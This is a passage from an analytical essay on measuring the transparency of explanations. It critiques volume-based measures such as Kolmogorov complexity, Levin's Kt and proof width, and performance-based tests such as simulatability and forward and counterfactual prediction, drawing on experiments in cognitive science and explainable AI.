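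Kalyuga and his colleagues attributed this to cognitive load, since experienced trainees had to process text that contained nothing new to them. The trainees' ratings of their effort supported this account. A volume measure would correctly predict that the shorter explanation was easier for experienced trainees, but using it to choose an explanation for beginners would have led to the wrong version.

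### Equal bits, unequal effort

Measures in bits might seem to avoid some of these problems, because bits count information rather than words on a page. Economists have tested something close to this idea in research on rational inattention, the theory that people decide how much attention to pay by weighing its benefits against its cost. In a popular version of the theory, the cost is proportional to the number of bits a person learns:

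cost = κ × (uncertainty before − average uncertainty after)

Both uncertainties are entropies, measured in bits, and κ is the weight on each bit, which is the same whatever the bit is about.

Suppose a screen shows 100 dots, and a viewer knows that either 49 or 51 of them are red, with equal chances. Finding out which is true gives her one bit of information. If the possibilities were 10 and 90, the answer would also give her one bit, so the formula implies that both tasks should take the same effort. But she could tell 10 from 90 at a glance, while she would probably have to count the dots to tell 49 from 51.

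Dean and Neligh (2023), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested such models in the laboratory. People adjusted their attention when the rewards changed, as the general theory predicts, but their behaviour did not fit a model in which the effort of attention is proportional to the bits of information gained. A more flexible model fitted better, partly because it allowed for some possibilities being harder to tell apart than others. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had already found that people's mistakes responded less to changes in reward than the bit-based model implies.

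These participants were answering questions for rewards, not trying to follow an explanation, so the results apply to readers only by analogy, though the analogy is fairly close. For example, a bank could tell a customer that her income was high enough, or that it could not rule out that her income was not insufficient. If both sentences settled the same yes-or-no question, they would give her the same one bit of information about her application, but the second would take her more effort to understand.

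The experiments support an assumption behind volume measures, that attention takes effort and people ration it. This assumption is a large part of the case for counting anything at all. But the experiments undermine the choice of the bit as a unit of effort.

### Keeping the comparison narrow

Defenders of a volume measure can reply that it was meant only for comparing explanations in the same format and for the same kind of reader. On this view, it shouldn't be used to compare a diagram with a paragraph, or to give one score for both beginners and experts. This answers the objections based on Larkin and Simon's pulley problem and on the differences between experienced and inexperienced trainees.

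The figures from Gigerenzer and Hoffrage support this reply. The shorter version did better in both formats, by 28% to 16% with probabilities and by 50% to 46% with frequencies. Ranking versions by size gave the wrong order only when comparing across formats. Most of the experiments that varied the size of rules also used a single format, and they found that longer lists took readers more time.

However, the reply fails for the laundry passage, where similar people heard prose that differed only in the position of one sentence. It also fails for McNamara's beginners, because every version they read was ordinary prose and the fullest was the clearest. A defender could say that prose with headings and linking words is a different format from prose without them, but unless she defined the formats before seeing any results, she could dismiss every possible counterexample this way.

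Accepting this reply also means giving up some of the comparisons people most need to make. A hospital designing a leaflet about screening has to choose between percentages, frequencies and a picture, and a score that works only within each format cannot help with that choice.

### Counting in the reader's own terms

Another reply is to count only in terms that the reader already knows. If she doesn't know what f1 means, its definition becomes part of the count, and Filan's two-term description turns into 256 layers of numbers, so it is no longer short. This reply also helps with McNamara's beginners. If a text omits ten connections that a beginner has to work out, the analyst can add those ten steps to the beginner's total, and the longer text may then have the smaller count. The omissions add little to an expert's total because she already knows most of the connections.

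Counting this way requires finding out what the reader knows, so the measure loses its main practical advantage of needing no readers. The analyst also has to establish what the reader knows before anyone reads the text, as with the elements in cognitive load theory.

Even perfect knowledge of the reader would not solve the problem of order. Surprisal (S) might seem to solve it, since the laundry passage is much more predictable to someone who knows the topic. But the listener also has to learn the topic, and if the order of the two carries no information of its own, the total is the same either way:

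S(topic) + S(passage, given the topic) = S(passage) + S(topic, given the passage)

For instance, the topic might carry 10 bits if it came first, and the passage after it 300 bits. If the passage came first, it might carry 308 bits and the topic only 2, because by then the listener could almost have guessed the topic. The total is 310 bits either way. A listener with unlimited memory could reinterpret the whole passage once she learned the topic, so the order wouldn't matter to her. The people in the experiment couldn't do that, so the order mattered to them, and a total in bits doesn't measure that effect.

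Knowing the vocabulary also does not help with the shared figure in the insurance office or with the dots. A reader may know every word in the clerks' manual and still be unable to predict the result, and a viewer who knows what "red" means still has to count the dots.

### A ceiling instead of a definition

The most modest reply is that a transparent explanation has a maximum volume. It can't demand more time or memory than the reader has, but staying within her limits doesn't guarantee that she will understand it. This answers every example of a short explanation that fails, including f2(f1(input)), the passage without its topic and the probability versions of the screening problem, because the defender no longer claims that short explanations are clear. It also allows a longer text to be better than a shorter one, if both are within the reader's limits.

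Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use volume in roughly this way. They judge an explanation by how far it moves a person's belief towards the conclusion the explainer wants her to reach. The designer considers cognitive load earlier, when deciding which explanations the program may consider. For example, the designer might let the program show only a few pictures at a time.

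An upper limit on the wrong quantity will still reject explanations that work, such as a recipe with twenty ingredients or a guide to a hundred garden plants, which readers can take one item at a time. Limits on reading time and on how many things a reader must consider at once are easier to defend, although the exact limits will vary between readers.

A ceiling also can't rank the explanations beneath it. All four versions of the screening problem state their facts in fewer than 60 words, so any sensible limit would accept all of them, even though three times as many answers were right with the best version as with the worst. Designers who want a ranking may be tempted to add a penalty for length. Yang and colleagues allow for this as well. In their formula, the program chooses an explanation x of a conclusion Θ with a probability proportional to

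P(Θ | x) × P(x)

where P(Θ | x) is the chance that the explanation leads the person to the conclusion, and P(x) is a weight that the designer can make smaller for more complicated explanations.

Suppose a long explanation succeeds with 90% of readers and a short one with 30%. If the two have equal weights, the program chooses the long one 75% of the time. If the designer makes the short one's weight four times as large, the program chooses the long one only 43% of the time, even though 90% of readers can still manage it.

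## Can a volume measure be repaired?

Most counterexamples to volume measures involve something that a count leaves out, such as the work of unpacking a short description or the order of the facts. Researchers have tried several ways of adding the missing quantity, some purely mathematical and some fitted to how readers behave.

### Adding the reader's time

In the 1970s the computer scientist Leonid Levin defined a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also charges for the work of unpacking a description, measured by the program's running time:

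Kt(x) = the smallest value of (length of p in bits) + log₂(steps p takes), over all programs p that print x

A commenter on Matthew Barnett's 2019 post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* proposed using Kt to formalise "de facto compressibility", or how far someone can compress a thing in practice. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable in principle. A program that contains x and prints it sets an upper limit on Kt(x), and only finitely many combinations of program and running time could beat it.

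For a human reader, however, Kt gives time far too little weight. It adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the score, so a million steps add about 20 bits, as much as two words picked at random from a list of 1,000. A person carrying out one step a second without a break would need about eleven and a half days. Another million steps would take another eleven and a half days and add one bit.

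The logarithm makes sense for a computer that has to search for the program. Each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so it costs the search as much as doubling the running time. But the reader of an explanation already has the program in front of her. She only has to read it and carry it out, so her time is closer to

time = (bits to read ÷ bits read per second) + (steps ÷ steps per second)

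Suppose a short explanation takes 200 bits to state and a million steps to work through, while a longer one takes 1,000 bits and 100 steps. Levin's formula scores the short one at 220 and the longer one at about 1,007. A person who reads ten bits a second and does one step a second would need eleven and a half days for the short one and 200 seconds for the longer one.

Measuring all the work each step requires, as Slack and colleagues did by counting operations, corrects this error, but someone still has to decide what counts as one step for a particular reader. Total time also doesn't distinguish the guide to a hundred garden plants from the account of the collapsed bridge, where the reader has to combine six findings at the end.

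### Adding what the reader has to hold

The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed a measure that might separate those two cases. *The Width of a Proof* (Hanna, 2014) explains his idea and relates it to other research on how people understand proofs. Gowers wanted to know what makes a proof memorable, and thought a good theory of this would also help explain what it is to understand one. He borrowed the word "width" from theoretical computer science and used it for the amount of storage an algorithm needs while it runs. A long proof can be narrow in this sense if the reader never has to keep much in mind at once.

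Computer scientists make this exact with the pebble game. A pebble on a line of an argument means that the reader is holding that line in mind. She can put a pebble on a premise at any time, but she can put one on any other line only while all the lines it directly rests on have pebbles. She can remove a pebble at any time. The goal is to get a pebble onto the conclusion, and the width is the largest number of pebbles in use at once when she plays to keep that number as small as possible.

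In a 15-line argument where each line depends only on the one before it, the reader never holds more than two lines at once. She uses line 1 to derive line 2, drops line 1, uses line 2 to derive line 3, and so on.

The tree starts from eight premises, grouped in pairs. Each pair supports an intermediate conclusion, the four intermediate conclusions support two further conclusions in the same way, and those two support the final one. To reach an intermediate conclusion, the reader needs three pebbles, two for the premises and one for the conclusion. She then has to keep that conclusion while she does the same with the next pair of premises, which brings the total to four. She also has to keep the result of the first half of the tree while she works through the second half, which brings it to five.

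| Argument | Lines | Most lines held at once |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 15 | 2 |
| Tree, finishing one branch before starting the next | 15 | 5 |
| Tree, with all eight premises first | 15 | 9 |

A count of lines gives all three the same score. Five lines is at the top of Cowan's range of three to five chunks, and nine is well beyond it. A writer who lists every premise at the start could therefore make a manageable argument unmanageable. Width grows slowly when the order is good. A tree with 1,023 lines needs only 11 pebbles, because each extra level roughly doubles the number of lines but adds one pebble.

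Because width depends on order, it can explain results that a total in bits can't. People who learned the topic of the laundry passage at the end would have had to remember every puzzling sentence until then, whereas people who already knew the topic could interpret each sentence and forget its wording. Repeating a definition can also lower the width, because the reader doesn't need to keep a pebble on it in the meantime.

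Computer scientists have shown that some logical formulas have short proofs, but that every proof of them takes a lot of storage. Even a careful writer could not avoid this by rearranging a proof.

The pebble game also has a loophole, because it counts every line as one item however much the line contains. A writer could put the whole argument into one line and get a width of one, which is much the same trick as describing 256 layers with f1 and f2. An analyst could prevent this by counting the chunks in each line, but she would need to know what the reader treats as a chunk.

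Unlike the lines of a formal proof, sentences in ordinary prose seldom cite the earlier ones they depend on, so two analysts might draw different trees for the same letter from a bank. If readers can look back at the page, a high width may also mean that they reread more, not that they fail to understand.

### Subtracting what the reader knows

Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, K(x | y), allows for prior knowledge. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. If y stands for everything the reader knows, K(x | y) is how much she would still have to learn.

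In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint suggests an informal version of the measure for machine-learned models, which is the length of the shortest description in terms of concepts a particular person already has. Flint points out that people easily understand some things that take a long time to describe formally, such as complicated social situations. Conversely, a ring in abstract algebra has a short definition but is hard to understand for anyone without the background.

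The mathematical version assumes that the reader sees every consequence of what she knows. A theorem's shortest proof might have 300 pages, but a short program can find it by checking all possible proofs in order of length. The proof therefore has a very short conditional description, given the axioms and the statement of the theorem. By this measure, a mathematician who knows both would have almost nothing left to learn from the proof, though she might need a year to follow it. Adding a penalty for running time would help, since nobody could carry out the search, but only if the penalty is much larger than Levin's.

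Cope and McBurney (2021), in *A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness*, use conditional complexity to score the reader instead of the text. They define a person's understanding of a subject p, and say that an explanation's effectiveness is her understanding afterwards minus her understanding before. In simpler notation than theirs, the formula is

understanding = r × c × i × u × (information she has about p ÷ K(p))

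The last factor is her share of all the information in the subject. The other four each come from a different view of what understanding is. One view is that it is a feeling, so r is 1 if she says she understands and 0 if she says she doesn't. Another is that it is compression, so c measures how compactly she stores what she knows about p. The factor i is higher when that knowledge is connected to other things she knows, and u is her performance on tests that require both knowledge of p and her background knowledge.

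Cope and McBurney's measure can sensibly be negative, for an explanation that leaves the reader more confused than before, and can change during a conversation, as when a teacher starts well and then says something muddling. But multiplying the factors gives odd results. A student who passes every test but doubts herself has r = 0, so the formula scores her understanding as 0. Another who says she understands and has 0.8 on each of the other four factors scores only 0.41.

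Nobody can calculate the score either, because it relies on Kolmogorov complexity and on AIXI, an idealised agent that makes perfect inferences, and neither is computable. Cope and McBurney acknowledge this and call for substitutes. Their formula also has no term for the length of the explanation, which is strange for a repaired volume measure. A page and a book count as equally effective if they leave the reader with the same understanding.

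### Weighing volume against what it conveys

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, keep volume in the formula but set it against what the explanation tells the reader. The information bottleneck is a method for summarising data while keeping what matters for some purpose. X is the full data, Y is what someone wants to predict, and Z is a summary that sorts the data into groups. The method looks for the summary that maximises

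I(Y; Z) − β × I(X; Z)

where I(Y; Z) is the number of bits the summary gives about Y, I(X; Z) is the number of bits it keeps about the full data, and β is the price of each bit kept. In CK's case, X could be everything the agency knows about its customers, Y their credit scores, and Z the categories that a letter uses to explain the scores. A category that doesn't help to predict the score would add to the price and bring nothing in return.

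In Sanneman and colleagues' main experiment, people crossed a grid of 25 squares, each worth between −1 and +1, trying to collect as much value as possible. The explanation was a coloured map that sorted the squares into one to eight groups. If every square is equally likely, putting them all in one group keeps 0 bits of information about a square's position, and giving each its own group would keep about 4.6 bits.

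Some maps grouped squares of similar value. Others grouped them by row or column, which kept a similar number of bits but gave less information about their values. The researchers could therefore vary the amount of information, which they call complexity, separately from distortion, the average squared error a perfect reader of the map would make in predicting the values.

After seeing a map, people ranked features by importance, chose the best path they could, and rated their mental workload on a standard questionnaire. A second experiment used colours instead of squares. Each experiment used two patterns of values, and each analysis included 45 people. The table shows the correlations, with a dash for those that were not statistically significant.

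| Values | Distortion and ranking | Distortion and path | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Squares, falling with distance from the best one | −0.97 | −0.63 | – |
| Colours, changing smoothly | −0.47 | – | – |
| Colours, changing in jumps | −0.40 | – | – |

Complexity predicted workload only weakly when the researchers looked at each pattern separately. When they combined the two patterns in each experiment and allowed for differences between people, more complex maps were associated with higher workload. Distortion predicted understanding much better, at least on the ranking task. This evidence suggests that whether a map shows the right things matters more than how much it shows.

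The strongest correlations, such as −0.97, show mainly that people could read the map. Distortion measures how much a perfect reader could learn about the values from the map, and in the ranking task people reported what they had learned from it. Nobody can rank squares correctly using a map that puts good and bad ones in the same group.

The colour experiment is a better test of the method's limits. The map was separate from the grid people had to cross, so they had to translate from one to the other. Distortion no longer predicted how good their paths were. Sanneman and colleagues think this extra step and lucky guesses may partly explain the result. The formula doesn't include how a summary looks or where it appears on the page. It also could not have shown whether percentages or frequencies work better in the breast cancer problem, because a perfect reader would reach the same answer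 from either.

Sanneman and colleagues suggest choosing the highest acceptable workload, finding the complexity that corresponds to it, and picking the explanation with the lowest distortion at that complexity. This fixes one problem with using volume only as a ceiling, because it ranks the explanations below the ceiling without a length penalty that might favour a short but useless one. Their version requires the true values in advance, though, and the exact calculation becomes slow for large problems.

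### Fitting the count to readers

Another approach still counts parts but weights each one according to how readers behave. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues did this in *COGAM* for charts that explain how a model predicts house prices. One kind of explanation has a bar for each fact about a house, showing how strongly it affects the price. This is easy to take in but assumes every effect is a straight line. Another kind has a separate graph for each fact, so it can show effects that level off, for example. The COGAM program mixes the two, using curves where they improve accuracy most.

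Abdul and colleagues counted "visual chunks", based on research showing that people take longer to read a line graph the more often it changes direction. A curve has one chunk more than it has turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. The total load is

load = curved chunks + α × straight-line graphs + β × bars

To find the weights, Abdul and colleagues had 305 people each study and memorise one of 27 versions, and related the logarithm of reading time to what the version contained. Each straight-line graph added 0.071 to the logarithm, each bar 0.048 and each curved chunk 0.039. They suggest that people process several pieces of a curve together.

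These weights are less reliable than they seem. In the original fit, for a given number of curved graphs, more chunks went with less reading time, the opposite of what the theory predicts. A chunk gets a positive weight only because versions with more chunks also had more graphs. The published weight for a bar, β = 0.686, also doesn't match the figures above, which give 0.048 ÷ 0.039, or about 1.2. The whole equation, including people's age and how well they remembered the charts, accounted for 34% of the variation in the logarithm of reading time.

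In the main study, 398 people saw charts with bars only, curves only or a mixture. They read the mixture about as quickly as the bars and remembered it about as well, while the curves took longer to read and were harder to remember. People then saw the charts again and answered questions such as how much the price would change if one fact about the house changed. On these questions, they made the largest errors with the bars, smaller ones with the mixture and the smallest with the curves.

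Even a count fitted to readers is fitted to one task. Abdul and colleagues calibrated theirs on the time people took to memorise charts, and it was a reasonably good guide for choosing a version for people who had to remember them. Someone who could look at the charts while deciding whether to build an extension would have been better off with the version that had the highest load. People's own ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between the three versions.

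The weights also apply to an unusual group of people. Only 23% of those who attempted the calibration study passed its screening, which included a chart-reading test, and 21% passed in the main study. Abdul and colleagues conclude that most lay users are not qualified enough to interpret such explanations. For the readers who failed the test, a sentence or two in plain words might have been more transparent than any of the charts, but counting visual chunks can't establish that.

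### When an explanation makes people worse

None of the counts so far compares an explanation with having no explanation. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) defines the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who studied it minus the accuracy of people who learned from the same examples without it. If the difference is negative, the explanation is harmful.

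Ai and colleagues propose that a useful explanation has to fit within a "cognitive window" with two limits. An explanation does harm if its rules are too complex to learn, and it brings no benefit if applying them takes at least as much mental work as solving the problem without them.

For the first limit, they count the possible sets of rules that a learner would have to search through:

B = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

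Here n is the number of clauses (single statements within the rules), m is the number of templates a clause can follow, p is the number of basic concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause. In the main experiment, m was 4, p was 2 and j was 2. Two clauses then give about a thousand possibilities (10 bits), four give about a million (20 bits) and seven give about 34 billion (35 bits), so each clause adds five bits. The first limit therefore caps the description length of what the reader has to learn.

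The second limit applies to the total number of symbols a person would have to consider while applying the rules to a case. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as ten symbols, one for each square and one for the board, and working out a single legal move takes 34. This total is closer to a count of the reader's steps than to width, because it ignores how much she has to hold in mind at once.

Ai and colleagues tested the window with noughts and crosses, disguised as a game of capturing territories on three islands so that people couldn't rely on practice. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine examples, then chose moves in 15 more positions. Half also got explanations in words and pictures, based on rules that a program had learned. The main analysis covered 58 people from Mechanical Turk whose first scores were neither very high nor very low.

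The explanation's effect depended on how many moves a player needed to win. When one move was enough, the explanation gave the rule "look for a move that wins", which saves no work, and it made no clear difference. When two moves were needed, the rule was to create two threats while leaving the opponent with none, and people who studied it did better than people who had only the examples (p = 0.028).

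For a win in three moves, the full rule had seven clauses, and the scores of the people who studied it went down (p = 0.005). Ai and colleagues think these participants learned only part of the rule. That would explain why the explanation lowered scores instead of leaving them unchanged, because someone who knows only part of a rule may apply it confidently in the wrong place.

The evidence for the window itself is weaker. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, and a follow-up with university students analysed only nine people, two of whom received no explanations. Ai and colleagues also used what participants wrote about their strategies after the test to work out how many clauses those same people could learn, which was two for the Mechanical Turk group and four for the students. They then used these limits to explain the harm from a rule with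 seven clauses. A fair test would set the limit using one group and use it to predict another group's results.

Even so, the second limit is a useful addition. A volume measure counts only the work an explanation takes, but a reader may want to know whether it saves her more work than it takes. Instructions for a door with a handle, for example, can be short and clear but save her no work.

### Adding structure

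The remaining problem is the one Wei Dai raised about Filan's pseudocode, in which every module is clear but the whole is a tangle. In *Search versus design*, Flint answers this by looking at how a thing divides into parts. Flint calls a description a "helpful story" if it is simple and accurate. It is accurate if a person can act as though the thing were as simple as the story without being harmed or surprised. For example, a programmer who uses a database needs to know only that one command adds a row to a table and another gets it back, not which parts of the computer's memory change.

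A thing is comprehensible, in Flint's sense, if it has a helpful story, its parts are comprehensible in the same way, and only a limited amount of "glue" connects the parts to the whole. A car meets this definition. The driver has a simple and accurate story about the pedals and the steering wheel, and a mechanic has one about the engine and each of its parts. A neural network that labels pictures as dogs or cats has a helpful story as a whole, but nobody has been able to divide it into parts that have helpful stories of their own.

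This definition moves the ceiling from the whole explanation to each level of it. Suppose a machine has 3,125 basic components, and each larger part divides into five smaller ones. A complete manual would be enormous. But a mechanic looking for one broken component reads descriptions of five parts, picks one, reads descriptions of the five parts inside it, and so on. She finds the component after five levels and 25 descriptions. The total volume matters only to someone who has to check everything.

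Flint's definition also distinguishes between the two insurance offices. In the office where each clerk uses only the previous clerk's box, a manager could divide the twenty clerks into four teams and describe each by what it receives and what it passes on. In the office where everyone can change a shared figure, no such division works, because a description of one team would become inaccurate as soon as someone in another team changed the figure.

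The same test applies to CK's twenty factors. An agency could group them under income, debts and payment history and give each group a one-line story. If the factors' effects add together, the stories would be accurate. If a second loan counts only against customers who recently changed jobs, the letter would look just as tidy, but some people who relied on the story about debts would be surprised.

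Flint focuses mainly on how to build things, and argues that engineers should design a thing and its story together. This is harder with things that already exist. A lender can choose a scoring system that divides neatly, but a botanist has to explain the trees that exist, and Flint notes that people have worked on that for centuries without finishing. Flint partly disagrees with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues for models simple enough to understand directly. In Flint's view, a thing can be complicated as long as it allows a simple and accurate account. For example, a 3D printer may be baffling on sight but easy to understand with a good manual.

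The definition is unfinished as a measure. "Simple" means having a shape convenient for a human to understand, which is close to what a measure of transparency was supposed to measure. Flint also gives no limit for the amount of glue and no way to count it. One way to find a limit would be to give people the descriptions of the parts, ask them to predict what the whole will do, and add parts and connections until they start to get it wrong.

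## Can transparency be measured by what the reader can do afterwards?

Performance measures test readers instead of the text, so they give the right result in most cases where volume measures fail. A short passage that baffles everyone gets a low score, and a longer text that beginners can follow gets a high one. It is hard to decide what readers should be able to do, how long they should have, and whether they may keep the explanation in front of them.

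### Working through every step

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposed a test that later researchers have often adopted. A machine-learned model is simulatable if a person can take its input and internal numbers and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

In a decision tree, the total number of questions can grow much faster than the number on any one path. Lipton therefore suggests there may be two kinds of simulatability, one that depends on the size of the whole model and one that depends on the work needed to make a single prediction. A tree with twenty yes-or-no questions on every path can have more than a million outcomes, but a reader with the tree in front of her can reach one of them by answering twenty questions, which might take two minutes.

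Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits might keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. That is still a wide range, since three orders of magnitude separate one minute from nearly seventeen hours. He also argues that no type of model is interpretable by nature. Linear models with enough terms, long rule lists and deep trees could all be less transparent than a compact neural network.

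Researchers have had to design their own tests of simulatability because, as *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) points out, no specific protocol exists for measuring it. That study gave people mathematical formulas and asked multiple-choice questions about the output, as well as questions about how a formula behaves when one variable changes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) instead makes decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth. This measures the size of the tree rather than what readers can do with it, and has all the weaknesses of other size measures.

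Filan's plan for translating neural networks into pseudocode includes a stricter time limit. He wants the translation to continue until each remaining piece is small enough that someone with pen and paper needs at most an hour to understand what it does. This rules out leaving f1 and f2 as they are. However, the limit applies to each piece, so a network with 10,000 pieces could still take one person five years of full-time work.

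### Putting the explanation away

In *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*, Matthew Barnett objects that Lipton's definition would exclude any model that outperforms people, because anyone who can carry out a model's procedure can perform as well as the model. A commenter replied that training might produce a very simple method that people had overlooked. For example, a five-question points system might predict heart attacks better than doctors do, and any doctor could calculate the score by hand.

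Barnett calls Lipton's version "decision simulatability" and proposes "theory simulatability" as an alternative. The reader studies a procedure for a few hours, then has to carry it out without her sources, using only a pen and a blank sheet of paper. She may take as long as she likes, but she can't copy out a table of numbers she never understood. Barnett later said he hadn't meant the definition to be precise.

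The philosopher of science Henk de Regt considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without calculating exactly. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as many small particles hitting the walls of a container can tell, without calculating the increase, that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because faster particles hit the walls harder and more often.

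These definitions can give different results for the same reader. Monte Carlo tree search chooses moves in a game by playing out many sample games, focusing mostly on moves that have gone well. Suppose a program using this method examines 100,000 positions before each move. A person who spent one minute on each position would need 69 days without a break to choose a single move. The program fails Lipton's test but passes Barnett's, because the person knows what to do at every step even though she can't predict the program's next move.

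De Regt's criterion gives a more informative result here. A person who understands the method can see, without playing out any games, that the program should play better with more time and may miss a trap that only one sequence of moves reveals.

The tree with a million outcomes gives the opposite result. A reader can follow any path while the tree is in front of her, but nobody could memorise it. A commenter argued that large decision trees and neural networks are both uninterpretable, and Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. A clerk who can keep the tree on her desk doesn't need to memorise it, but a regulator checking for discrimination needs an overall picture of the tree.

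Taking the explanation away is a rough test for such a picture, because it also penalises the reader for forgetting details she would normally look up. CK, the Austrian customer, can reread the agency's explanation as often as she likes, so a test from memory would underestimate how well it serves her.

Another commenter suggested that neural networks pass Barnett's test if the reader has the training data. Training adjusts random starting numbers to fit a set of examples, and computers generate those starting numbers by a fixed rule. In principle, a reader who knew the rule, the training method and the examples could produce the same network by hand. Barnett answered that this would make only the training procedure transparent, and that the reader would also have to memorise all the examples.

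The test excludes this case only because there happen to be too many examples to memorise. With few enough, the reader could pass without knowing anything about how the finished network makes decisions, just as a gardener can grow a tomato from seed without knowing how the plant makes sugar. Lipton uses a separate term, algorithmic transparency, for understanding a training method. He doubts that neural networks have even this, because nobody can guarantee in advance that their training will work on a new problem.

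The training recipe fails De Regt's criterion, as it should, because its reader can't foresee what the network will do. The criterion is harder to turn into a score, because someone has to decide which consequences are characteristic. One way to apply it is to ask readers "what if" questions. Slack and colleagues found that people took much less time to say how a small change would affect a model's answer than to calculate the original answer, which suggests that they didn't repeat the whole calculation. But their answers for the neural networks were close to guesses, so speed alone is not evidence of insight.

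### A comprehension test for rules

School reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and answers questions about it, inspired a more exact definition by Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They studied logic programs, which are sets of rules for deciding whether something is true. They define the comprehensibility of a program P for a population S as

C(S, P) = the average share of new cases that people from S classify correctly after briefly studying P, without seeing it again

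The new cases are a random sample of those the program covers. The definition also specifies a group of readers, so a program can have different scores for programmers and non-programmers. Muggleton and colleagues measure the length of the "brief" study separately, as the average time people spend on the program before applying it.

The first trial used four family relationships: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The programs used the name "p" for each relationship, and participants answered seven questions about who stood in that relationship to whom. They also tried to give p a meaningful name. The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language the programs were written in.

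Some students saw rules with the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names. Others saw the same rules with the words replaced by q1 and q2 and the names by two-letter codes. Students who saw the familiar words and names scored higher on average for all four relationships, but the difference was statistically significant only for grandfather. The researchers estimated that difference at about one and a half questions out of seven, and it depended on how the rules were written. Counting symbols would give both versions the same score.

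The researchers also tested whether an extra term made the rules easier. They defined p1, which meant "parent", and used it to shorten the longer programs.

| Relationship | Lines without p1 | Lines with p1 | Students who named p correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score of students who named p wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 | 28 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 | 50 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
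| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 | 54 | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Ancestor | 4 | 4 | 32 | 5.8 | 3.1 |

Reducing the great-grandparent program from eight lines to three had little effect. The only evidence of a benefit was weak (p = 0.09) and came from students who saw meaningless names and hadn't had to think of a name for p first. The four-line ancestor program caused the most trouble. It refers to itself, since a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor, so students had to apply the rule repeatedly. But it always came last, so some students may have been tired.

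Students who recognised a relationship answered more questions correctly, but asking students to name the relationship first did not generally help. Perhaps those who understood the rules could do both tasks, and asking for a name did not help the rest.

The trial departed from the definition by letting participants see the program again with the first question or the request for a name, so their scores don't measure how much they could remember.

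In the second trial, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the grandparent rules as facts about chemical reactions. They gave 22 students examples of pairs of substances that did or did not produce an "exothermic" reaction, and asked them to find the rule. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.8 out of 7 on the questions. After seeing rules that a program had learned, they averaged 5.2.

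These students had already practised on one set of questions, which might explain part of the improvement. But another 21 students, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different from 5.2, so the rules seem to have helped a great deal. Without a comparison like this, a high score could come from easy questions or from what readers already knew.

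### Predicting new and altered cases

Muggleton and colleagues' rules settled every case, so anyone who followed them would get full marks. Explanations of neural networks are usually partial, so readers have to work out how the network will treat cases the explanation doesn't mention. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well readers do this in two ways outlined by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, a reader sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, she sees an input, the model's output and an explanation of that output, and predicts what the model would do if the input were different. For example, she might learn why a bank's model refused an applicant, then predict its decision if the applicant earned €200 more a month.

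Counterfactual questions also suit explanations of events that happen only once, because readers can't be tested on predicting a recurrence. For example, an engineer could explain a bridge's collapse to readers and then ask them whether the bridge would have stood if someone had replaced a rusty bolt.

Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed asking people to predict a model's output for a case after seeing an explanation of that same case. Hase and Bansal point out that this can reveal the answer, because many explanations include the model's prediction. So in their forward test, people saw explanations of different cases from the ones they had to predict. They also chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that nobody could do well just by knowing the correct answer. Everyone had to answer every question and took the test both before and after seeing explanations.

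The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. They predicted whether a model would judge a film review positive or negative, or whether it would judge that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, they were right 63% of the time for the reviews and 71% for the incomes.

Hase and Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped readers predict a model's outputs, and most made no clear difference. LIME, which lists the facts that most influenced a prediction and gives each a weight, raised readers' accuracy by 11 percentage points on a model that predicted incomes. Explanations that compared a case with a typical example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points. A combination of four methods gave readers more information but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

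These results are fragile. Hase and Bansal found two significant results in twenty comparisons, but they could expect about one by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error were mostly around nine or ten points, so the tests could easily have missed a modest benefit. Participants also looked at the examples a second time when they got the explanations, and the second look alone may have helped them.

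### Good predictions from bad explanations

Forward simulation depends on the explanation being faithful as well as clear. To measure how much faithfulness matters, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people graphs of a wavy line and asked whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. A graph belonged to class A if one short section of the line had an added peak, and to class B if that section had an added valley. The rest of the line had similar random peaks and valleys, so people needed a coloured highlight to find the right section.

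The AI was imaginary, so the researchers could control exactly how correct the highlight was. For one group, it fully covered the right section. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it fell on that section. Participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the highlight in the right place | People | Average accuracy |
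|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69% |
| 85% | 51 | 62% |
| 70% | 50 | 54% |
| 55% | 48 | 53% |

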